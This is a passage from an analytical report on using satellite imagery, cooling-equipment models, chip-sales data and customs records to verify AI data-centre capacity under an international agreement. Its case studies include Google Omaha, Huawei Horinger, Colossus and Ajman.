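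An international agreement could provide better sources for checking labels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using documents from companies that supply specialised data-centre parts, and inspecting suspect sites. Inspection gives the clearest answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that anyone inside a large data centre would recognise it immediately from the server racks and cooling equipment.

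Permits and press releases identify data centres, but hardly anyone publishes proof that a building is not one. Visits would also provide that proof. The same proposal mentions sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted. Each ordinary smelter they found would be a confirmed negative, and an especially useful one because its heavy power supply might lead a reviewer to mistake it for a data centre.

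All these sources favour large, well-documented sites in open countries. The public sources are also hard to keep independent of the reviewers, who may have seen a famous site in the news. Error rates measured on such sites will probably be too low for sites elsewhere. If reviewers recognise 95% of known American data centres but only 80% of those in a more closed country, applying the American rate there would leave the corrected total about 16% too low, even with every false alarm removed. To measure the local rate, the verifier would need confirmed sites in that country, preferably chosen at random rather than by its government.

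## Converting visible equipment into power and AI compute

The number of megawatts per hectare varies so much between sites that multiplying an area estimate by a typical value, the simplest way to estimate power, does not give a useful result.

For the first two sites below, Epoch AI traced the land area on free Sentinel-2 images and took building sizes from a blueprint and an engineering firm's figures. The Ajman figures come from its builder's announcement, as reported by FAS. Power figures are for total capacity, not IT power.

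| Site | Total power (MW) | Buildings (hectares) | Whole site (hectares) | MW per hectare of building | MW per hectare of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 300 | 7.3 | 39 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1,176 | 36 | 350 | 33 | 3.4 |
| Ajman, United Arab Emirates | 100 | 10 | not given | 10 | not given |

Colossus 1 has about four times as much power per hectare of building as Ajman. If a survey found 100 hectares of data-centre buildings in a country, with a 10% margin of error, their total power could still be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,100 megawatts, depending on which of the two sites was typical. Land area is no better a guide to power, because Abilene has much more open ground around its buildings than Colossus 1.

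Data centres with the same roof area can use very different amounts of power, mainly because some operators pack their equipment more densely than others. Servers sit in cabinets called racks, each taking up about half a square metre of floor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs uses over 100. A roof's outline also doesn't show how many storeys the building has.

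Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares their roofs in satellite images. Two buildings in the south zone have dense rows of cooling towers and chillers. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. An estimate based on area would give all four the same power.

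### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to carry out of the building. A site's cooling capacity therefore indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI estimates this capacity with a regression model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Analysts can measure the model's inputs from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the ground each unit covers. Epoch AI uses separate models for cooling towers, which evaporate water, and air-cooled chillers, which blow air over refrigerated coils.

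The estimate for one unit then leads to the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that does not come from the computing equipment, such as from lighting and power supplies. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, which is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Assuming 1.4 for a site where 1.2 is correct would overstate total power by 17%, which is small compared with other errors in the calculation.

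Google's site in Omaha illustrates the first step, with one building that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

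This confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula gives 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power for the building, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the inventory, lists only 79 megawatts per building. The entry doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers for breakdowns and very hot days, or it may run the towers well below their rated capacity. Applying the formula directly would overstate the building's IT power by a factor of at least 2.2, even with every fan counted correctly.

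### How accurate the cooling model is

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how it operates. Based on manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI says the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. The actual errors have been smaller. The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity. Elsewhere, they were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips. Further analysis suggested that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

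If the estimate is 100 megawatts, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range would be about 60 to 167 megawatts.

The model would probably be less accurate on new sites than it was in these tests. Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data used to test it. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so agreement with them doesn't prove that either figure is right. A stronger test would use sites not used for tuning, preferably chosen at random, with power figures from meters or inspections.

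FAS makes a looser comparison for Colossus 1. It reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts and calls this in line with the published figure of 300, but a range that wide would also have agreed with a published figure of 450.

These conversions fail if the analyst misidentifies the equipment, as Epoch AI did when it calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building at Fairwater. Analysts can use area to catch such mistakes, though it is a poor basis for the estimate itself. At the density of Colossus 1, a 1.5-gigawatt building would need 37 hectares, slightly more than the combined area of all eight computing buildings at Abilene.

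The model can't be used on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. This could leave out a lot of capacity, since Amazon runs New Carlisle, one of the largest sites in the inventory.

### Other ways to estimate a site's power

Where cooling is hidden or ambiguous, backup generators may help in estimating a site's power capacity. Operators often install enough of them to supply the whole site at its peak, and air-quality permits usually give their capacity. But sometimes the backup capacity is much lower than the peak, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Counting generators would therefore tend to underestimate capacity at the sites that matter most. Permits also describe plans that the company may have changed since.

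Substations gave a good estimate of the power supply at Colossus 1. The Memphis utility's annotated satellite image, from July 2024, showed an 8-megawatt substation and the planned location of a 150-megawatt one. A later image showed a third substation about as large as the second, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which would bring the total to 308. In May 2025 the utility announced that the site would receive 300 megawatts, with 8 from the first substation, 142 from the second and another 150 in the autumn. The estimate was less than 3% too high, but it depended on the utility having published the capacity of a similar, adjacent substation. FAS cautions that exact estimates may not be feasible from images.

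FAS also suggests looking at images taken during construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. Nobody appears to have tested how accurate this method would be.

Epoch AI had six sources on power at Abilene, some of them direct reports of the site's capacity and others estimates from cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent value. For eight buildings, the total is 1,176 megawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts that the developer, Crusoe, planned. The lowest value would give 1,112 megawatts and the highest 1,520.

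The six sources are within 37% of each other, which is good agreement for a site without public metering. But the gap between the chosen value and the highest one is 344 megawatts across the campus, more than all of Colossus 1. In a dispute, a government would favour whichever source suited it. The parties could limit this by agreeing beforehand how to weigh permits, company statements and cooling estimates when they conflict.

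### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Converting power into computing performance takes three more formulas:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

performance = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

H100e = performance / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Server overhead covers the parts of an AI server other than its AI chips, such as memory, networking and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For servers from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, although that figure comes from an Nvidia server's specifications. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 57,000 of them. If each chip performed as well as 2.5 H100s, roughly the level of Nvidia's B200, the site would have about 144,000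 H100e.

When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can calculate IT power from that number. Epoch AI considers the result more trustworthy than an estimate based on cooling.

Chip figures are easy to misread. Nvidia's data sheets normally give performance "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the calculations and doubles the headline speed. Epoch AI halves these numbers because most uses can't take advantage of sparsity. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so 50,000 GB200 chips could be read as 100,000 GPUs, but a company reporting that number usually means 50,000 GPUs. An agreement that relied on declared chip counts would need to define what counts as one chip.

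Usually nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned when the site opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mixture of two generations of TPU.

The assumed generation can matter more than the power estimate. At Omaha, Epoch AI gives every building 79 megawatts of IT power, but very different amounts of computing performance:

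| Building at Omaha | Operational | H100e added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The whole site now has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in 2028, so compute per megawatt would rise about 2.7 times. The fifth building would have ten times the computing performance of the first on the same power. In May 2026, the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty, so their figures depend on Google's construction plans and future chips. The difference between buildings 1 and 3 is already almost threefold.

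Epoch AI could also miss chip replacements in older buildings, because it infers the chips largely from the date a building opened. If Google eventually refitted building 1 with the chips projected for building 5, it would add about 360,000 H100e without using more power, and there might be no visible change to the roof.

The largest sites show the same upward trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that compute per megawatt at the frontier doubles roughly every two years, so a conversion factor written into a treaty would soon be out of date.

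### Huawei's chips at Horinger

Chinese sites need a separate conversion because American export controls have kept the best Nvidia chips from many Chinese companies, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Cottier and Bye made the most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site, the Horinger campus. They first excluded its north zone because they judged that the few cooling towers there could hardly support modern AI servers. Huawei's documents mention servers designed for large AI models, which suggests that much of the rest of the campus is for AI.

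The cooling model gave 286 megawatts of IT power for the four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones. The inventory's figure is lower, at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, which reduces the four-building total to about 216 megawatts. It also counts only the three buildings that seem to be running.

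Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B were operating. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e. The estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom. If the cooling model's typical error were the only uncertainty about Horinger, and those errors were again normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval would be about 53,000 to 125,000. The remaining uncertainty presumably comes from the chips and the share of racks in use, which suggests that sharper images would narrow the interval only modestly.

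Sales data provide a check on estimates for individual sites. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of the 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, a plausible share for one of China's largest AI sites. If the site estimates added up to more chips than Huawei had made, some of those estimates would have to be wrong.

Newer chips don't always raise compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects a building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 for the buildings now operating there. It assumes that Huawei will fill the building with its Ascend 950DT, and its figures imply that each of these chips is worth only about half an H100. Extending the trend at Omaha to Horinger would have predicted a rise in compute per megawatt, where Epoch AI expects a fall.

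The choice of measure therefore affects comparisons between countries. At the end of November 2026, Horinger had about 14% as much IT power as Colossus 2 but only 5.5% as much computing performance. Cottier and Bye put the latter figure at 7%, before Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2. A cap in megawatts would allow Chinese companies far less computing than American ones for the same power. A cap in H100e would avoid this disparity but be much harder to check from images.

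H100e is an imperfect measure of what a site can do. It counts peak 8-bit operations, which suits training AI models, but running finished models also depends heavily on how quickly chips move data in and out of memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap on H100e could therefore still allow a large increase in the number of AI agents a country can run.

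### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who made the 2023 count of data centres by size, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As FAS summarises their argument, it is difficult to determine the number or type of chips, or the power consumption, from an image. FAS accepts that satellite images can't show GPUs indoors, but replies that they can still be used to verify visible infrastructure and construction, and to support broad estimates of capacity.

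Epoch AI's later work answers part of the objection. Power capacity differs from power consumption, but analysts can often estimate capacity within a factor of 1.4 when the cooling equipment is visible and correctly identified. That is precise enough to distinguish a 50-megawatt site from a 500-megawatt one, but not to determine whether a site has exceeded a 100-megawatt limit by 10%.

Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about the type of chips. Epoch AI identifies the type from sales records, company disclosures and dates, and its estimate of the number of chips depends on the type. The images supply only the power estimate and help to establish the date. This works reasonably well for companies that buy openly, but a country that was breaking an agreement might also conceal its purchases. If Horinger's 170 megawatts ran smuggled Nvidia chips with the same compute per megawatt as Abilene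 (about 1,240 H100e), the site could look exactly the same from above but would have about 210,000 H100e, over two and a half times the published estimate and well above its confidence interval.

Using chip sales data to estimate what is inside a site also carries some risk of circular reasoning, because Epoch AI bases its chip figures for xAI, and partly for Amazon, on its analysis of their data centres. It says it uses only the independent parts of the sales data for these estimates. A verifier would have to do the same, or the two sets of figures would appear to confirm each other.

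How much the objection matters depends on what an agreement limits. If it limits megawatts, visible equipment is direct but imprecise evidence. If it limits H100e or operations per second, the verifier also needs trustworthy records of where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart wanted to track chips from the factory onwards.

### Installed capacity and actual use

Heim and Pilz's remaining point about power consumption applies even when the capacity estimate is perfect. IT power and H100e both measure capacity, and actual use may be much lower if racks are empty or chips are idle. FAS notes that analysts can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast the fans are turning, so it treats the results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use.

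Images sometimes show signs that a building is running. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another image, some fans had coloured "ghosts". Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each. Both signs show that some cooling was on when the satellite passed, but not how much of the computing equipment was working. The absence of these signs proves little, because vapour is often invisible in warm, dry air and operators may switch off some fans when the load is low.

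A finished building may also not have its servers yet. One of the four at Horinger had shown no sign of operation by September 2026, when a local government notice reported that Huawei had filed its completion papers. Epoch AI allows three more months for fitting the servers and expects the building to start running in late December. Depending on the definition, the four buildings had 286 megawatts of IT power in November 2026 (everything the cooling could support), 216 (allowing for empty racks) or 170 (only the buildings in operation). A government could honestly declare any of the three, so an agreement would have to specify which definition applies.

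Thermal images may eventually help. SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, has released an image of an American data centre and says it shows which chillers and transformers are active. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the site is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, probably one that uses 700 megawatts. The image is evidence that large loads are visible from orbit. But a bitcoin mine gives off heat just as an AI data centre does, so a thermal image can't show what the chips are computing.

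Idle chips should count towards a cap on capacity, because their owner could switch them on at short notice. A verifier checking a limit on training runs or energy use would learn more from the site's electricity meter than from its cooling equipment.

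## Measuring construction and growth between two dates

If governments agree to slow the growth of AI computing, a verifier has to measure how much capacity a country added between two dates. The simplest way is to estimate the total twice and subtract. The estimate of growth is much more precise if both totals come from the same sampled buildings.

### Returning to the same buildings

The standard error (SE) of the change is

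SE of change = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two totals and ρ is the correlation between their sampling errors. Suppose a verifier estimates that a country had 100 data centres at the first date and 112 at the second, each with a standard error of 5. With two separate samples, ρ is zero and the increase of 12 has a standard error of 7.1. Its 95% margin is ±14, so there may have been no growth at all. If the verifier returns to the same buildings and ρ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 3.2 and the margin to ±6. Separate samples would have to be five times as large to match this.

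The errors are correlated because most buildings keep the same use. A sample that happens to contain too many data centres at the first date will usually contain too many at the second, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes most of the excess. Analysts can record the change at each sampled building, which is usually zero, and estimate the total change like any other total, without knowing ρ in advance.

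Some errors in converting cooling units to power also cancel in the growth rate. If the conversion overstates every site's power by 20%, a real rise from 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts is estimated as a rise from 1,200 to 1,800. The estimated increase in megawatts is 20% too high, but the growth rate of 50% is correct. The errors cancel only if they are the same at both dates, which they may not be if new sites use a different type of cooling.

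Returning to the same buildings helps less when growth is very fast. If capacity more than triples in a year and the standard error rises with it, from 5 to 16.5, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard error of the change by only a quarter, from 17.2 to 12.9. The correlation would probably also be lower, because most of the capacity at the second date did not exist at the first.

The same reviewers should judge both images of a building side by side. In the illustrative design with 200,000 buildings, labelling one unchanged, sampled unflagged building a warehouse in the first image and a data centre in the second would add 99 data centres to the estimated growth.

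### Adding buildings that are new

In Tigray, every sampled pixel existed in both years, so the team could sort the land into gain, loss and two stable classes. But a sample of buildings drawn at the first date can't include any built later. Revisiting only those buildings would capture extensions and conversions but miss new sites, which may account for most of the growth.

The verifier can compare free images from the two dates, list the large buildings that have appeared, and sample them as a separate stratum. Their capacity at the first date was zero, so all of it counts as growth:

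growth = estimated change in old buildings + estimated capacity of new buildings

The samples of new and old buildings are independent, so the variances of their estimates add. Suppose 4,000 large buildings have appeared, and reviewers find 40 data centres among 400 chosen at random. The estimate is 400 new data centres, with a 95% margin of ±118. If the estimated change among the old buildings has a margin of ±60, the combined margin is ±132. Checking 1,600 of the new buildings instead of 400 would reduce the combined margin to about ±84.

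Demolished buildings stay in the sample with a capacity of zero at the second date. The estimate also needs a rule for the stage of construction at which an unfinished building starts to count.

### From cleared land to cooling units

FAS lists the construction stages as site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. The table combines FAS's descriptions with Epoch AI's.

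| Stage | Free 10-metre images | Paid images of about 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site | Vehicles, fences and early roads |
| Foundations and steel | Little more than a change of colour | Slabs, metal framing and unfinished sections |
| Roof | New roofs and their approximate date | Equipment on the roof |
| Cooling and power equipment | No individual units | Type and number of units, and the fans on each |
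| Start of operation | No direct sign | Sometimes vapour or moving fans |

A 10-metre pixel covers as much ground as about 1,100 pixels of 30 centimetres. Even a 5.5-metre fan at Google's Omaha site would fit inside a single 10-metre pixel.

Epoch AI says the free images are available about every three days, though cloud can obscure them, while sharp images are sporadic. An analyst can therefore often date a roof more precisely than the cooling units installed after it. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both.

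Those 150 days make a large difference when growth is fast. In a country whose capacity doubled every seven months, buildings with finished roofs would have about 63% more total capacity than buildings in operation.

Start dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its dates to be within six months of the true date 80% of the time for most sites, and within three months for the record-holding sites, which it has researched more closely. Growth is therefore easier to measure over a year than over a quarter.

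### The price of repeat images

FAS says a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $300 each, images of the 2,300 buildings in the illustrative design would cost $690,000. A quarterly survey would cost $2.8 million a year, and a monthly one would cost $8.3 million. At $3,000 an image, the quarterly survey would cost nearly $28 million a year.

Free images can reduce the cost. If they show building work at 100 of the 2,300 places, the verifier could buy sharp images of those 100 and of 200 chosen at random from the rest, for $90,000 a round. The random sample is needed because a company can add cooling units to an existing building without any change visible at 10-metre resolution. If none of the 200 has changed, up to 1.5% of the 2,200 without visible building work could still have changed, or about 33 places.

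A survey with enough money may still be unable to get an image on the planned date. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the image suppliers Planet Labs and Vantor have restricted access during a conflict. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images for tactical advantage. A survey that relied on one or two commercial suppliers could fail to get its second image when governments most distrusted each other.

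### Ajman's steelwork

Khazna Data Centers announced the Ajman site on 15 October 2024. The company planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said it had already broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, since it shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a road.

The company said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. In April 2025 it claimed that the steel structures were finished, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand. Later images are stronger evidence against the claim. On 28 May and 10 June, workers still seemed to be laying concrete slabs. On 22 August, thin metal framing stood on much of the foundation, but the eastern end was still exposed.

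FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the change in schedule is harder to explain by wording. In the April announcement, Khazna gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase", more than a year after the site was supposed to be running. FAS notes that data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the new date was more realistic.

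An analyst who relied on the first announcement would have added 100 megawatts to the country's total in the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from 13 November showed significant progress on the roof. Even if the roof was finished that day, Epoch AI's 150-day rule would put the start of operation in April 2026 at the earliest.

FAS could follow Ajman closely because free sharp images happened to exist for several dates. It could not choose those dates, and it had no such images for the four and a half months between November 2024 and April 2025.

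Companies can also announce capacity too early at sites that are already running. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts.

### Gas turbines at Colossus

xAI began installing gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis soon after the project became public in June 2024. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) put the combined generating capacity of the 35 turbines in the aerial photographs at 422 megawatts, about the same as a nearby public gas power plant.

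The photographs could show how many turbines there were but not whether they were legal, and sources disagree about the permits. FAS dates the offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the county had no permits on file in August 2024, that xAI applied for 15 turbines in January 2025, and that the county approved them that July. Gas Outlook also dates the application to January 2025. If the January date is right, xAI had no permit for any of the 35 turbines when the photographs appeared. County officials argued that temporary turbines did not need one, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected that view in January 2026.

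The mayor of Memphis said only 15 of the turbines were running. Later that April, the law centre commissioned aerial thermal images, and Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. The centre was campaigning against xAI and later took part in lawsuits, but FAS also says 35 turbines are visible in the aerial images.

After the centre threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines not covered by its permit application. FAS counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October, fewer than the 15 the county had approved by then. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that by January 2026 the company had placed 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. A verifier who drew the boundary of Colossus 2 around its buildings would have missed them.

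Turbines are also a poor measure of a site's size. In May 2025 the first Colossus site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid. Adding the 422 megawatts of turbines would give 572 megawatts, nearly twice the 300 usually quoted for the site.

### How quickly images go out of date

Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the computing performance of the largest site dates from June 2026, and it had published no newer rate by late November. If a site grew at that rate, an image taken t months ago would show this share of its present capacity:

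share = 2^(−t/7)

A month-old image would show 9% less than is there now, a three-month-old image about 26% less, and a six-month-old image 45% less.

The growth rate comes from only ten record-setting observations. Epoch AI's main estimate is 3.3-fold growth a year, but when it varied the capacities and dates at random in 1,000 simulations, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. At rates in that range, a three-month-old image would show 19% to 33% less than the present capacity.

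Few sites grow this smoothly. The record passes from one site to another, and each site grows in steps as buildings open. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Papillion site was 80,000 H100e in both August 2024 and May 2026, so an old image would have been as good as a new one. At Colossus 2, the August 2026 estimate of IT power was 24% too low by late November. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the record may soon stop growing for a while.

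The record also doesn't measure total capacity. A country could double its capacity by building many medium-sized sites without ever having the largest one. Epoch AI separately estimates the world's total AI computing capacity from chip sales and financial reports. According to a summary, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), the 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is six to eight months. The two growth rates happen to match, but neither can be used as an estimate of a particular country's growth.

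Old images distort a growth rate most when their age differs between the two surveys. Suppose capacity doubles every seven months and the surveys are a year apart, so the true growth is 3.3-fold. If the images in both surveys are three months old, each total is 26% too low but the growth rate is right. If the first survey uses fresh images and the second uses three-month-old ones, the apparent growth is only 2.4-fold. The verifier should therefore record the date of every image and try to keep image ages similar in both surveys.

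### Thermal images and the start of operation

Detecting heat from cooling units or transformers could provide an observed start-up date in place of the assumed 150 days. In *SatVu's Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion (2026)*, the satellite company says its images can reveal that a data centre has started up days or weeks before a public announcement. It gives no error rates, and its example is the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu published that image before HotSat-2's launch, so it is not evidence of what the new satellite can do.

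Independent confirmation of HotSat-2 is limited to its launch and operational status. The World Meteorological Organization's *HOTSAT-2* confirms the March 2026 launch and lists the satellite as operational. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images, of two oil refineries and a gas plant. SatVu says it imaged the refinery in Cuba two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. No independent test appears to have shown that HotSat-2 can detect when a data centre starts operating.

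The satellite's resolution of 3.5 metres should be enough to make out some equipment. One of Omaha's cooling-tower fans would cover about two pixels, although the small fans on an air-cooled chiller would blur together. According to the WMO record, the satellite crosses the equator at noon, so it passes over again around midnight. Night images would be easier to interpret, because the sun heats every roof during the day.

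For now, aircraft and drones provide better evidence. The flight over Memphis distinguished running turbines from idle ones, and Floodlight's journalists did the same with a drone in January 2026. Both flights passed close to sites that were already known, and a foreign government might not permit such flights. To test the satellite, researchers could compare its dates with electricity records for newly built data centres, including some that stood finished but idle.

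## Estimating what the imagery misses, including hidden sites

Having reviewers check a random sample corrects for data centres that the classifier misses, but not for those that the reviewers also miss. Suppose a country has 1,350 data-centre buildings, and 150 of them look like warehouses even in the sharpest images. Reviewers would label any of these in the sample as warehouses, so the estimate would average 1,200. Quadrupling the number of checks would halve the margin of error, but the estimate would still average 150 too low.

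### Four kinds of miss

| Kind of miss | Why reviewers do not count it | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the sampling frame | It has no chance of selection | Random blocks of land, newer images |
| Too small to recognise | Its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's | Power data, chip accounts |
| Inside an ordinary building | It takes up part of a factory, hospital or office block | Power data, inspections |
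| Deliberately hidden | Its operator has disguised or removed the usual signs | Informants, chip accounts, inspections |

Data centres inside ordinary buildings are common but mostly too small to matter here. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites a 2018 survey that found data-centre rooms in about 116,000 American commercial buildings. Deliberately hidden sites are probably much rarer, but each is more likely to matter, since hiding a few office servers wouldn't be worth the effort.

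The confidence interval doesn't account for these misses. It measures how much the estimate would vary if the same reviewers checked a different random sample. A site that they can't recognise, or that isn't in the sampling frame, adds nothing to the estimate in any sample, so it doesn't widen the interval.

Farmland surveys have this problem too, but a government that wanted to break an AI agreement could make it worse by reading the labelling rules and putting its chips wherever the method was weakest. In their sampling protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues ask analysts to publish their labels and images, and Epoch AI describes the three features it looks for. Reviewers who recognise 95% of ordinary data centres might therefore recognise hardly any of the hidden ones.

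Random selection still helps against such an opponent, because knowing the sampling design isn't enough to predict which buildings the verifier will check, provided that the verifier draws the sample after the sites are built and keeps it secret until the checks begin. But it helps only if the checks can distinguish a hidden site from an ordinary building.

### Coverage, with chip sales as the total

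Coverage is the share of all real capacity that a list or survey includes. Measuring it requires a total that does not come from the same search for sites. Epoch AI uses its estimate of chip sales:

coverage = computing performance at the tracked sites / computing performance of the chips sold worldwide

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its inventory covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing the tracked compute by that share gives an estimated world total of about 2.2 times the tracked amount, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.3 times.

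Most of the sales estimate comes from company accounts, which would include a chip even if nobody had found the building it went to. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models using what the company tells investors, then divides each share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts' estimates of the number of chips, so the total is less reliable for China, where a verifier might most want a reliable figure.

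Nvidia's figures allow a partial test of Epoch AI's model. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low, but at roughly 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the model's total computing performance is about 7% too low. That is good agreement for an estimate from revenue, though the test is not fully independent because Epoch AI also used Huang's statement to help set its Hopper prices.

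The 54% of compute outside the inventory includes older sites, which Epoch AI mostly excludes, and smaller ones, to which it gives less priority, so it is not an estimate of how much has been deliberately hidden. Much of the rise in coverage, from about 15% in November 2025, came from adding sites that had never been secret.

Tracing who owns the chips gives a somewhat better limit on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million. They use this million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each of these chips had the computing power of one H100, the cluster would be two-thirds the size of Colossus 2. The bound is therefore too high to rule out a serious violation.

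### Chip accounts for one country

A party to an agreement needs a total for one country, and customs records can help divide the world total among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs records are least reliable for smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A verifier who used only Malaysia's records would have missed most of this trade.

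Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The report reaches this figure by combining two estimates of the same quantity:

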